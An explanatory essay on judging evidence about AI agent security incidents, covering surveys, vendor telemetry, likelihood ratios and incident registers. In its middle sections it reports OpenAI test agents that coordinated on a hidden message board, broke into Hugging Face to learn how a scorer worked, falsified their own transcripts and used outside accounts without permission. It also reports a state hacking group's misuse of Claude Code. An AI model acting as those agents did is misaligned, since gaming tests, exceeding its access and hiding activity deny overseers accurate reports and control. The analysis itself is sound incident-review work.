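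The third problem, false answers about rare events, works like the false alarms in telemetry. If 10% of unaffected companies mistakenly answer yes, a true rate of 9% would appear as 18%, the share of confirmed incidents in the VentureBeat survey, while a true rate of 87% would appear as 88%. These false positives therefore matter most for the narrow, carefully defined results, which otherwise look the most trustworthy.

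Respondents can also answer "no" when their organisation has had an incident. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months. NeuralTrust's chart shows only "yes" and "no", which add up to 100%, so people who didn't know presumably chose "no" or skipped the question. NeuralTrust described the 80.5% who said no as organisations that "have not yet experienced" an incident, but some of them may have had one without noticing.

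Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed" in the findings of cybercrime surveys (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, 2011). That seems too harsh for yes-or-no questions about agents, which avoid the worst of the three problems. Outsiders can also repeat a survey. NeuralTrust printed its question in full, so a university could ask a random sample of companies the same question and check whether the result is close to 19.5%.

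### How the 88% became Cisco's

People who repeat a survey result often credit it to a different source. The website Intelligibberish published two articles on the 88% figure. *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* attributes it to the State of AI Agent Security 2026 report, which is correct but incomplete. *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* lists it among the headline statistics of *State of AI Security 2026*, a report by the network equipment company Cisco.

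The two titles differ by one word, which probably explains the mistake. Cisco describes its report as covering attacks on AI systems, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and government policy. The 88% in the second article still covers "confirmed or suspected" incidents over the past year, as it does in Gravitee's survey. Attributing the figure to Cisco makes it look stronger than it is, because Cisco runs a large security business and readers could easily assume that the 88% came from its sensors.

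The second article's headline also contrasts the 88% with the 29% of companies that felt ready to secure their agents. The 29% appears to be Cisco's figure. If so, the two percentages come from different groups of people who answered different questionnaires, and comparing them can't show how many of the companies with incidents were unprepared.

VentureBeat's survey went through a similar change. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* credits the 54%, along with the 18% and 36% figures, to Gravitee and "over 900" respondents. Gravitee's press release gives 88%, so two different incident rates are now attributed to the same report.

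### How one in eight AI breaches became one in eight incidents

A survey of people can also be reported as a share of breaches. In March 2026 HiddenLayer announced that "one in eight reported AI breaches" was linked to agentic systems. According to the press release, the findings come from the survey of 250 leaders, so the figure describes breaches that respondents reported. The release doesn't give the number of breaches, so one in eight could mean 5 out of 40 or 20 out of 160.

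Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report* garbled the sentence into "1 in 8 companies reported AI breaches are now linked to agentic systems", which a hurried reader could take as a share of companies. Digital Applied's *AI Agent Security* changed the claim much more, stating that one in eight "enterprise security incidents" involves an agentic system and citing CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* and incident response data from Mandiant as evidence.

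The change of unit makes the claim far larger, because most security incidents have nothing to do with AI. If AI breaches made up a tenth of all incidents, one in eight AI breaches would be one in eighty incidents. The change of source also presents questionnaire answers as the records of two firms that investigate break-ins.

Digital Applied doesn't mention HiddenLayer beside the statistic, but the figure probably came from HiddenLayer. The article calls one in eight "a 2026 average", which a report for 2025 could hardly contain. It also says unauthorised AI tools affect 76% of organisations, the same percentage that HiddenLayer's press release gives for organisations that call such tools a definite or probable problem. Treating Digital Applied's figure as support for HiddenLayer's would probably mean counting one survey twice.

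Publishers can also be inconsistent about their own surveys. HiddenLayer's press release gives a sample of 250 people, but its web page for the same report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), advertises research from "500+ security professionals". Gravitee's press release says that 47% of agents are not actively monitored, while CSO Online says that 53% are unmonitored and Intelligibberish says that 47.1% are monitored.

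Somebody may have swapped the two shares, or the percentages could come from different people, since Shadow AI Watch reports that Gravitee's study drew on the 750 executives and a separate set of 919 participants. Gravitee based its widely quoted estimate of 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue" on the 47%. With 53%, the same calculation gives about 1.7 million.

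## Reports of single incidents

Survey respondents don't have to describe the incidents they report, so nobody else can look those incidents up. A report on a single incident usually gives a date and often names the organisation affected. That organisation can confirm or deny the report, and it has records that the first reporter didn't write. An incident may also leave artefacts, such as a malicious package in a public registry, a change to a program's code, or a server log. Other people can examine these even if they don't trust anyone involved.

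An artefact rarely settles every question about an incident. The PromptLock samples, for example, showed what the program did but not who had written it. A report of one incident contains several claims: that an event occurred, that an AI system carried it out, that the system acted more or less on its own, and that it did a certain amount of harm. Some of these can be almost certain while others are little more than guesses.

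### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, was the first public account of the July 2026 breach. The company wrote that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had found no tampering with the public models or datasets, and it did not know which AI model the agents used.

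On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

OpenAI explained in its August technical report how the two companies had made the connection. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

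OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records strongly corroborate each other. The companies observed the event separately and collected their evidence before comparing it, and the evidence matched on the credentials, the account and the server. Their later publications are less independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's detailed timeline of the attack.

| Party | What it saw for itself | What it learned from others |
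|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Actions on its own systems, and logs from an outside sandbox that the agents used | That the agents belonged to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its agents' actions, messages and written reasoning | That Hugging Face's investigators had found the same credentials, account and server |
| METR and Redwood Research | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Some technical details of the intrusion |
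| JFrog, whose software the agents broke through | Flaws in its own product | How the agents had used them |

JFrog's evidence is public. The release notes for its updated software list eight flaws credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). The list confirms that the flaws existed, but not that the agents used all eight, because OpenAI also reported flaws that its models found in a later review.

### Where the 1,200 and the 700 come from

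The best-known numbers about the breach come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

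This was one joint investigation. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on it, posted a summary on Redwood's site the next day under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). Treating the two publications as separate confirmations would count the investigation twice.

Both numbers come from OpenAI's logs. Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the message board's location. That search returned 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. The total, 1,196, is probably the source of the 1,200 figure.

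To count the attackers, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and label agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped, such as searching the internet for leaked Hugging Face credentials. Agents counted as "taking part" therefore did not necessarily break in. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, so some of the transcripts it labelled came from its own instances. METR reported no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

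Ordinary mistakes seem more likely. In a similar search for agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts, the classifier found 96 cases but missed several, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The figure of 700 could easily be off by dozens, but that would hardly change the conclusion that hundreds of agents joined in.

Hugging Face could not have produced either number from its own records. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's timeline, in which it attributes about 17,600 recovered actions to "the agent", in the singular. When many agents use the same accounts and outside sandbox, the victim can count their actions much more easily than it can count the agents.

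The researchers were able to check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. By their second visit they had about 285. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could find who wrote only 3 of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that those 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied the much larger set.

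When the researchers repeated the test on the larger set, they found the likely author of 99 out of 100 sampled messages, so the true share is probably at least 95%. The test compares the transcripts with the message board, and OpenAI supplied both, so it would not reveal agents missing from both. But it did expose a serious gap in the first set, which OpenAI filled in response.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The agreed period of study began on 26 June, although Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers could look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The researchers did not assess how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI had responded well.

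METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR also explains how it got its numbers, which Check Point's report doesn't do for the fivefold rise.

### Which claims changed

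Between July and August, the evidence that the break-in happened got stronger, but the explanation of why it happened changed. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its models had been trying to get the solutions to the ExploitGym test, and Hugging Face inferred the same in its timeline. In a second article, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

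METR's team, which had the agents' written reasoning, reached a different conclusion. The agents could already work out the answers that the test asked for, but they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The earlier explanation has some support, since the agents did download private files belonging to a similar test. Purpose is harder to establish than a break-in, and establishing it here depended on AI systems summarising transcripts that were too long for people to read in full.

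In its first disclosure, Hugging Face gave two figures for the agent's activity, "tens of thousands of automated actions" and "more than 17,000 recorded events". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the larger figure, but the later total of 17,600 is close to the smaller one. Both can be true, because some actions may have left no record, but the company has published a count only for the smaller figure.

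The August reports also give different counts of the Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI wrote that an agent found 14 in a public dataset, while METR wrote that an agent found two working ones. The other twelve may not have worked, or the reports may describe different finds. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its contents, so nobody had reconciled the two accounts.

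OpenAI's announcement on 21 July left out some earlier warnings. According to its August report, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that revisions like these don't mean the public reporting failed, but that changing claims silently would have been a failure. That seems right, since OpenAI added dated updates to its July announcement that let readers see what it knew at each stage. Readers can also see that the doubts were about the agents' purpose, never about whether the breach took place.

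### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a hacking group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to the report, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

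Anthropic was the main source for all of this. It had the records of what the hackers asked Claude to do and how Claude responded, but it named none of the 30 organisations, so outsiders couldn't ask them whether the account was true.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the 80% ransomware paper, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of files, that other defenders can look for in their own logs. The complaint is fair, because a company that wondered whether it was one of the 30 had nothing to search for. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Victims often have good reasons to stay anonymous, but publishing the hackers' internet addresses wouldn't have revealed who the victims were.

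Indicators would have helped to check only some of the claims. Another company that found the same addresses in its logs could have confirmed that someone had attacked it, but not that an AI system did 80 to 90% of the work, because a command usually looks the same to the victim whether a person or an agent typed it. Checking that estimate would require access to Anthropic's records, like the access METR's team had to some of OpenAI's.

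The estimate is also hard to interpret. Suppose a person makes 5 decisions and an agent runs 1,000 commands. The agent has performed

1,000 / 1,005 ≈ 99.5%

of the actions. If the person spent ten hours choosing targets and checking results while the agent ran for ten hours, the agent's share of the time was only 50%. Without knowing what Anthropic divided by what, a reader can't compare its 80 to 90% with an estimate for another attack. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, so the hackers had to check its results.

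Anthropic first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second during the attack. The day after the announcement, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could have guessed that the original figure was too high, but only Anthropic had the logs to correct it.

| Claim | Evidence in the Hugging Face breach | Evidence for GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke in | Separate records at Hugging Face and OpenAI | Anthropic's account, with no named victim |
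| AI agents did it | Hugging Face's inference, then OpenAI's transcripts | Anthropic's records of how the hackers used Claude |
| The agents acted largely on their own | OpenAI's transcripts, which METR's team analysed | Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% |
| The attack did harm | Hugging Face's investigation and OpenAI's transcripts | Anthropic's statement that a few intrusions succeeded |

When Hugging Face first published, it had less evidence than Anthropic for one of these claims, that agents had run the attack "end to end", because it couldn't see what instructions the agents had received. METR's team later examined those instructions. The agents were told to solve a test by a specific method and that other methods would fail, so nobody at OpenAI appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face.

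None of this makes Anthropic's account false. A company has little obvious reason to invent a story about spies misusing its product, although the story also makes the product look capable. OpenAI's admission likewise reflects badly on the company while making its technology look capable, since it described the breach as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Readers can discount some of OpenAI's claims about capability and still be confident that the break-in happened, because Hugging Face reported it before either company knew whose agents were responsible.

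### What disclosures leave out

The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented, but outsiders had to wait for some of the facts and still don't have others.

Information about the breach came out in stages. The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own after ten days, and METR published its counts after 46 days.

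An average of such delays over recent incidents would probably be too low, because it can include only incidents that are already public. If an incident in August 2026 takes 200 days to become public, it can't appear in an average published that October.

Careful readers can disagree about whether a company has disclosed the exact model. For example, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol but described the model behind about 95% of the agents only as an internal research model. In a collection of 50 incidents, classifying one incident differently would change the share with a disclosed model by 2 percentage points.

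Other companies need the missing model name to know whether they use the same system, and anyone checking how far an agent acted on its own needs the missing transcripts. OpenAI kept its transcripts private, apart from short extracts in METR's report, and cited intellectual property when it limited the quotations. Such transcripts may also contain stolen passwords and working methods of attack, which is a better reason to withhold them. A confidential review like METR's protects both kinds of information, but readers then depend on the reviewers and the terms they accepted.

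Root causes take longer to establish, and companies may not know them when they first disclose an incident. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in more depth. METR would like independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, those investigations, which would examine how training and deployment led to the behaviour. METR's own investigation at OpenAI didn't establish this, because the role of training was outside the agreed scope.

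### Cases don't add up to a rate

A well-documented case shows that a kind of incident can happen, but not how often. Collecting many cases doesn't give a rate either, because the collection leaves out the agents that ran without trouble and the incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed. If the collection doubled within a year, agents might have become more dangerous or more common, or companies might have become more willing to report problems.

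Published cases aren't a random sample of incidents either. A case usually becomes public because somebody noticed it and had a reason or a duty to talk about it. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages in unexpected places since May, and some had reached the internet without permission. The public learned about this mainly because a later group of agents broke into another company.

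A rate is hard to calculate even within the Hugging Face breach. METR reports that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, and that OpenAI removed some of the quantitative details. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, but only about 0.8% of 90,000.

An exact percentage wouldn't predict the result of the next test either, because the 700 decisions to attack weren't independent. According to METR, participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. If that agent had failed, or if OpenAI had closed off the message board, the same number of agents might have produced no breach.

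The number of incidents is just as uncertain. The breach could count as one incident because it had one main victim. But OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services without permission, so another editor could reasonably count five.

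## How to weigh a telemetry-only figure

Published cases can't show how common agent incidents are, so anyone who wants a rate usually turns to a vendor's figure. A reader can weigh that figure in six steps: find who published it first, restate the claim with the unit and population actually measured, list what else could have produced the number, estimate how likely the same report would be if the claim were false, count the separate sources behind it, and only then decide what to conclude.

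A reader who believes a telemetry-only figure is taking the company's word for it, a kind of evidence philosophers call testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is some reason for doubt. For many vendor figures, both camps would probably agree that the company's word is not enough, because the reader often has a specific reason for doubt, such as an update to the detector during the period the figure covers.

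Whoever makes a claim should be sincere and competent, meaning in a position to know. Competence varies by topic. Check Point's analysts are very well placed to count their own detections but much less well placed to know what attackers are doing elsewhere, even if they are equally sincere about both.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a listener who knows nothing about a crime can still check whether a witness was at the scene and had good eyesight. Similarly, a reader who can't inspect a detector can ask whether it was installed where the events happened and how often it errs on known examples.

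### Trace the claim and restate it

Check Point Research mentions in its 2026 report that GreyNoise recorded around 91,000 attack sessions probing language-model systems in a single quarter. GreyNoise published the figure first, so a reader can look there for the dates and the definition of a session. The claim is then that, in one quarter, one company's sensors recorded about 91,000 sessions that the company classed as attacks. One person with a script can open thousands of sessions, and probing a server isn't the same as breaking into it. This narrower claim is still useful to someone who runs a language-model server.

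Tracing a figure to its source can uncover a wrong attribution, as with the survey result credited to Cisco, or small changes in wording. Check Point Research repeats the result of Lakera's npm scan but says the leaked settings files contained "live credentials", while Lakera's own list included logins for developers' local test accounts. Both publications describe the same scan by one corporate group, so the second adds no support to the first.

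In *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2017), Kantor, Egan and colleagues studied how organisations decide which shared warnings to believe. They suggested labelling every incident report as either the initiating report or a secondary one. Roundups of statistics rarely label their figures this way, so readers have to trace the source themselves. If the links lead to a page with no method and no further link, the number has no known source and shouldn't be repeated.

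### How probable was the report anyway?

Most rival explanations for a vendor's figure come from the detection formula: more customers, more traffic, a changed detector or more false alarms. How much they weaken the vendor's claim depends on how likely they were, taken together, to produce the same report, so a long list doesn't refute the claim by itself.

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

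likelihood ratio = P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

A reader multiplies their prior odds on the claim by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the report was equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the odds should stay the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor would report a rise in attacks with probability 0.95 if attacks had risen and 0.70 if they hadn't. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.36. A reader who started with even odds, 1 to 1, now has odds of 1.36 to 1, and the probability of a rise is

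1.36 / (1.36 + 1) ≈ 58%.

The vendor's report raised the reader's probability that there was a rise from 50% to 58%. Suppose that a public count, which anyone can repeat, would show a rise with probability 0.90 if there had been one and 0.20 if there hadn't. Its likelihood ratio is 4.5, which would take the same reader from 50% to about 82%. The public count is slightly more likely than the vendor's report to miss a real rise, but it is better evidence because it is much less likely to show a rise that didn't happen.

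The result depends heavily on the second probability, the chance that the vendor would report a rise in a quiet period, which the reader usually has to guess. If that chance is 90%, the report raises the reader's confidence in a real rise only to 51%. If the vendor followed a fixed panel of customers with an unchanged detector, the chance might drop to 20%, and the report would raise the reader's confidence to 83%. Private telemetry can therefore be as convincing as a public count if the vendor rules out the main other explanations for the rise.

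The reader's starting odds matter too. David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that testimony carries less weight the more unusual the event it describes. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that attacks rose fivefold in two months, a report with a ratio of 1.36 raises that to about 7%. The same report can leave a reader fairly inclined to believe that attacks rose but still very doubtful that they rose fivefold.

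### What commercial interest changes

One of Hume's reasons to suspect witnesses was that they have an interest in what they affirm. A vendor's interest mostly affects the chance of a report when nothing has changed, and it can do so without anyone lying.

Suppose a vendor tracks 12 measures of attacks on agents. Attacks in general haven't changed, but each measure has a one in ten chance of rising sharply in any given quarter because of chance or a shift in customers. If the measures move independently, the probability that at least one of them rises sharply is

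1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72.

The vendor then reports on that measure. Every number in the report is correct, but the vendor would have found a rise to report in 72% of quiet quarters. Choosing the starting month or the definition after seeing the data has a similar effect.

Readers can avoid much of this problem by following a measure that the vendor named in advance. In the example, one particular measure has only a 10% chance of rising sharply in a quiet quarter. Check Point's 2026 report is its second annual edition, so the third could continue the same chart of long and short payloads, whatever the new data look like.

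Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a reason to give a favourable result from a company less weight than the same result from a non-profit, but it doesn't show that any particular company-sponsored study was wrong. The companies may, for example, have paid for research on drugs that already looked promising.

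An unfavourable result from an interested party deserves more weight than a favourable one. The invented vendor above would fail to report a rise with probability 0.05 if there had been one and 0.30 if there hadn't. If it examines its data and announces that nothing has changed, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth, and the reader's probability of a rise falls from 50% to 14%. That is a much bigger shift than the increase from 50% to 58% when the vendor reports a rise. Netscout's report that reflection attacks had fallen deserved extra weight for this reason. A vendor's silence is weaker evidence than such an announcement, because the vendor may never have examined its data.

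Vendors also have reputations to protect. Hume gave more credit to witnesses who had a great deal to lose if caught lying, and who described events so public that a lie would surely be caught. A security company has a great deal to lose, since its customers pay for its judgement, but hardly anyone could catch a mistake in a telemetry-only figure. A reader who has already allowed for the vendor's interest in the second probability would count it twice by discounting the figure again because the vendor sells security products.

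### Count origins, not repetitions

When a second source repeats a claim, its likelihood ratio has to take the first report into account:

P(second report if the first exists and the claim is true) / P(second report if the first exists and the claim is false)

Suppose a news site reprints 40% of a vendor's press releases without checking them. It is just as likely to reprint a false release as a true one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.40 / 0.40 = 1, and the article adds no evidence for the vendor's claim. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. He shows that a source adds no support if it is equally likely to repeat true and false claims, even if it doesn't repeat everything it hears.

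Reports from three vendors with separate data can provide more support than one. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.36 and the vendors' errors are independent, the combined ratio is about 2.5, which raises a reader's confidence that the rise is real from 50% to 71%. But the errors may share a cause. Suppose harmless documents are getting longer everywhere and setting off more false alarms. Once the first vendor has reported a rise that didn't happen, each of the others might do the same with probability 0.90 instead of 0.70. Each extra report then has a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, and all three together raise the reader's confidence to about 60%.

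The table collects these invented examples and adds a reader who started at 20%.

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Reader who started at 50% | Reader who started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's report | 1.36 | 58% | 25% |
| The same report, repeated three times | 1.36 | 58% | 25% |
| Three vendors with a shared source of error | 1.51 | 60% | 27% |
| Three independent vendors | 2.50 | 71% | 38% |
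| One repeatable public count | 4.50 | 82% | 53% |

Kantor and colleagues warn that shared reports can form an "echo chamber", in which organisations keep repeating one piece of information. They also point out that verbal ratings are hard to combine. If two reports each give a threat a "middle" confidence rating, it isn't clear whether the second should make a reader more or less worried. Likelihood ratios avoid this, because a ratio above 1 always raises the probability and one below 1 always lowers it.

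A customer can sometimes add a separate source of evidence. A system administrator told Kantor and colleagues that a state information-sharing centre had asked the administrator's organisation to check its logs, because finding the same activity there would make the centre more confident. A customer who only counts alerts from the same vendor's detector will repeat that detector's mistakes, so somebody should read the flagged text.

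### What the figure can support

A vendor's count is a lower bound on the number of attacks only if somebody has confirmed the cases and removed the duplicates. People often treat the count as a minimum because they reasonably assume the vendor missed some attacks, but it may also include false alarms and duplicates.

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 detections. Its analysts read a random sample of 200 and find that 60 (30%) are real attacks. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so probably at least about 2,300 of the detections are real. If the 60 attacks came from 12 campaigns, the vendor can claim at least 12 campaigns. It can't scale that up to 600 for all 10,000 detections, because the unread ones may belong to the same 12 campaigns.

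A lower bound on the number of events among a vendor's customers is also a lower bound on the number worldwide, since the worldwide number includes those customers' events. The same reasoning doesn't apply to rates, because the customers aren't a random sample.

Without confirmed cases, a figure may still be evidence of whether attacks rose or fell. If the vendor kept the same customers and detector, and the traffic was otherwise similar, a clear rise in detections is good evidence that attacks on those customers increased, though not of how large the increase was. If any of these things changed, the figure may support only the claim that such attacks exist, and even that claim requires at least one confirmed case.

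### Match the use to the strength

How good the evidence needs to be depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Check one's own logs | A plausible report that describes what to look for |
| Restrict what an agent may do after it opens outside documents | Confirmed cases or tests in which the attack worked |
| Buy a detection product | Its error rates on the buyer's own traffic |
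| State that attacks are rising in general | Several separate origins, preferably including a repeatable count |
| Publish a national rate | A representative sample of the country's organisations |
| Set an insurance price | The frequency and size of losses at comparable firms |

A telemetry-only figure is usually enough for the first use. If a log search costs $500 of staff time and finding a leak early saves $50,000, the search is worthwhile when the chance of finding one is above 1%. A team can think its own chance might be that high without believing the vendor's trend. Similarly, Kantor and colleagues argue that a team may reasonably install a quick software patch before a slow one, even if it has less confidence in the warning behind the quick patch.

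An insurer needs much better evidence. Suppose the average loss is $50,000 and the annual frequency is between 0.2% and 1%. The expected loss per customer is then between $100 and $500 a year, and a fivefold rise in detections doesn't narrow that range. An insurer who charges for the low end could lose heavily, while charging for the high end could send customers to a cheaper rival.

### The fivefold figure

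Check Point Research first published the fivefold rise, so the press release and news stories that repeat it add no support. The claim is that the median rate at which Check Point's products flagged long items as malicious was about five times as high in May 2026 as in March. The link to indirect injection is a separate inference.

According to the report, detection rates for short payloads stayed broadly stable. If Check Point had made its detector more sensitive to everything, or had signed up many customers who were under attack of every kind, those rates should have risen too. Their stability is therefore some evidence against both explanations.

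The stable line for short items is much weaker evidence against explanations that concern only long items, such as better detection of attacks inside documents or more false alarms from longer ones. The line could also look stable while long items grew as a share of traffic. If long items went from 5% to 25% of traffic, short items would fall from 95% to 75%, and detections in short items would drop by about a fifth as a share of all traffic. A drop from 0.20% to 0.16% would look broadly stable on a chart that runs from 0 to 1.0%.

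How much weight the report deserves depends on the claim. Check Point would be very unlikely to publish a fivefold rise in its own detection rate if its logs contained no such rise. If that chance is 2%, and the chance of publishing a real rise is 95%, the ratio is 47.5, and a reader who started at even odds would become about 98% confident that the detection rate rose. For the claim that attacks on Check Point's customers became more common, a reader might put the chance of seeing the same report without such an increase at 50%, lowered from 70% because short payloads stayed stable. The ratio is then 1.9, which gives about 66%. All these probabilities are guesses, but they don't need to be exact to show that the first claim is far safer than the second.

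The evidence for a rise from March to May comes from a single source. The scan of 1.2 billion addresses used data from October 2025, and the ten verified cases, which came from outside research, don't form a trend. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious web injections over a period that ended in February, which makes a later increase a little more plausible, but none of these sources measured the spring.

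Check Point's figure is enough for a security team to look through the long documents its agents opened in those months, and far too little for a national rate. A careful author could publish this sentence:

Check Point reported that the median rate at which its products flagged long prompts as malicious rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1%. It did not say how many customers the figure covers or whether its detector changed, so the rise may not mean that attacks increased.

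## How incident registers can record verification

Editors of incident registers, like authors who quote a vendor's figure, have to pass on somebody else's claim without making it look better checked than it is. A typical record links to a source, but readers often can't tell whether anyone confirmed the event or the editor only confirmed that somebody had reported it.

### What current registers check

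Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security for AI systems, runs the *Agent Incident Registry*, which has one permanently numbered record per event under the heading "Verified agent incidents". To create a record, the company's curators must fetch at least one supporting source and copy a sentence from it word for word. They mark a record as medium confidence if it has only secondary sources. They quarantine leads they can't verify and exclude them from the counts.

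The curators also separate realised harm from demonstrations. If a researcher shows that an agent could be tricked into deleting somebody's files, the curators record the case but don't count it as harm. According to Enkrypt AI's *About AIR* (2026), most public lists mix the two, "and once mixed the counts mean nothing". That is slightly overstated, but anyone who wants to know how often agents do damage needs separate counts.

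The word "verified" overstates what the quotation rule achieves, because a quote proves that somebody published a report, not that the event occurred. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second in the GTG-1002 attacks, and corrected this a day later. A curator who copied the original sentence would have quoted Anthropic accurately but recorded a false claim. Enkrypt AI words this carefully on its About page, which asks for a quote "confirming the report", but its *Submit an incident* (2026) more loosely asks contributors for a sentence "that confirms what happened".

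The medium-confidence label depends on how close a source is to the event, not on whether anyone else saw it. A vendor's blog post about an attack on an unnamed customer is a primary source, so the label wouldn't apply, even though nobody outside the vendor can check it. A newspaper story that draws on interviews with the victim is a secondary source but may well be better evidence.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The June 2026 copy lists 44 incidents, and outsiders can check some of them much more fully than others. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and publishes the transcripts. Another 24, more than half the list, came from two companies' public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it releases with new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR notes that public material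 about an incident often contains very little information. The last two came from companies that shared them anonymously, so readers don't know which companies to ask for details.

METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far beyond its task the agent knowingly went. The scores measure how serious the behaviour was, not how strong the evidence is, so an incident with a full transcript can get the same score as one with a short summary. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating but included only the cases it found most interesting, so the list isn't a count of incidents.

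None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs. This is reassuring about those 44, but an agent that had erased its logs would be much less likely to be on the list. METR makes a similar point and says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI and sorts them into incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Some entries come from news about vendors' reports. For example, *AI Agents' Rapid Adoption Leads to Security Incidents and Risks* summarises coverage of a Microsoft security report that described attacks on the memory of AI agents. The monitor classed the entry as an incident because the article reported observed attack campaigns.

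OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* covers a report in which 32% of organisations had experienced breaches involving APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The OECD monitor classed the entry as a hazard because the article reported no specific AI incident that had caused harm. It gave the same label to *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*, an entry about a vendor's forecasts.

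An AI system wrote the summaries and the reasons for all three classifications, and the OECD warns readers not to present them as its official views. "Hazard" is a sensible label for the 32% figure. "Incident" is harder to defend for the Microsoft report, since the entry's summary names no victim, date or particular campaign. The entry also adds one to the incident total however many attacks the report covers, so the monitor's monthly incident counts partly reflect how often vendors publish reports.

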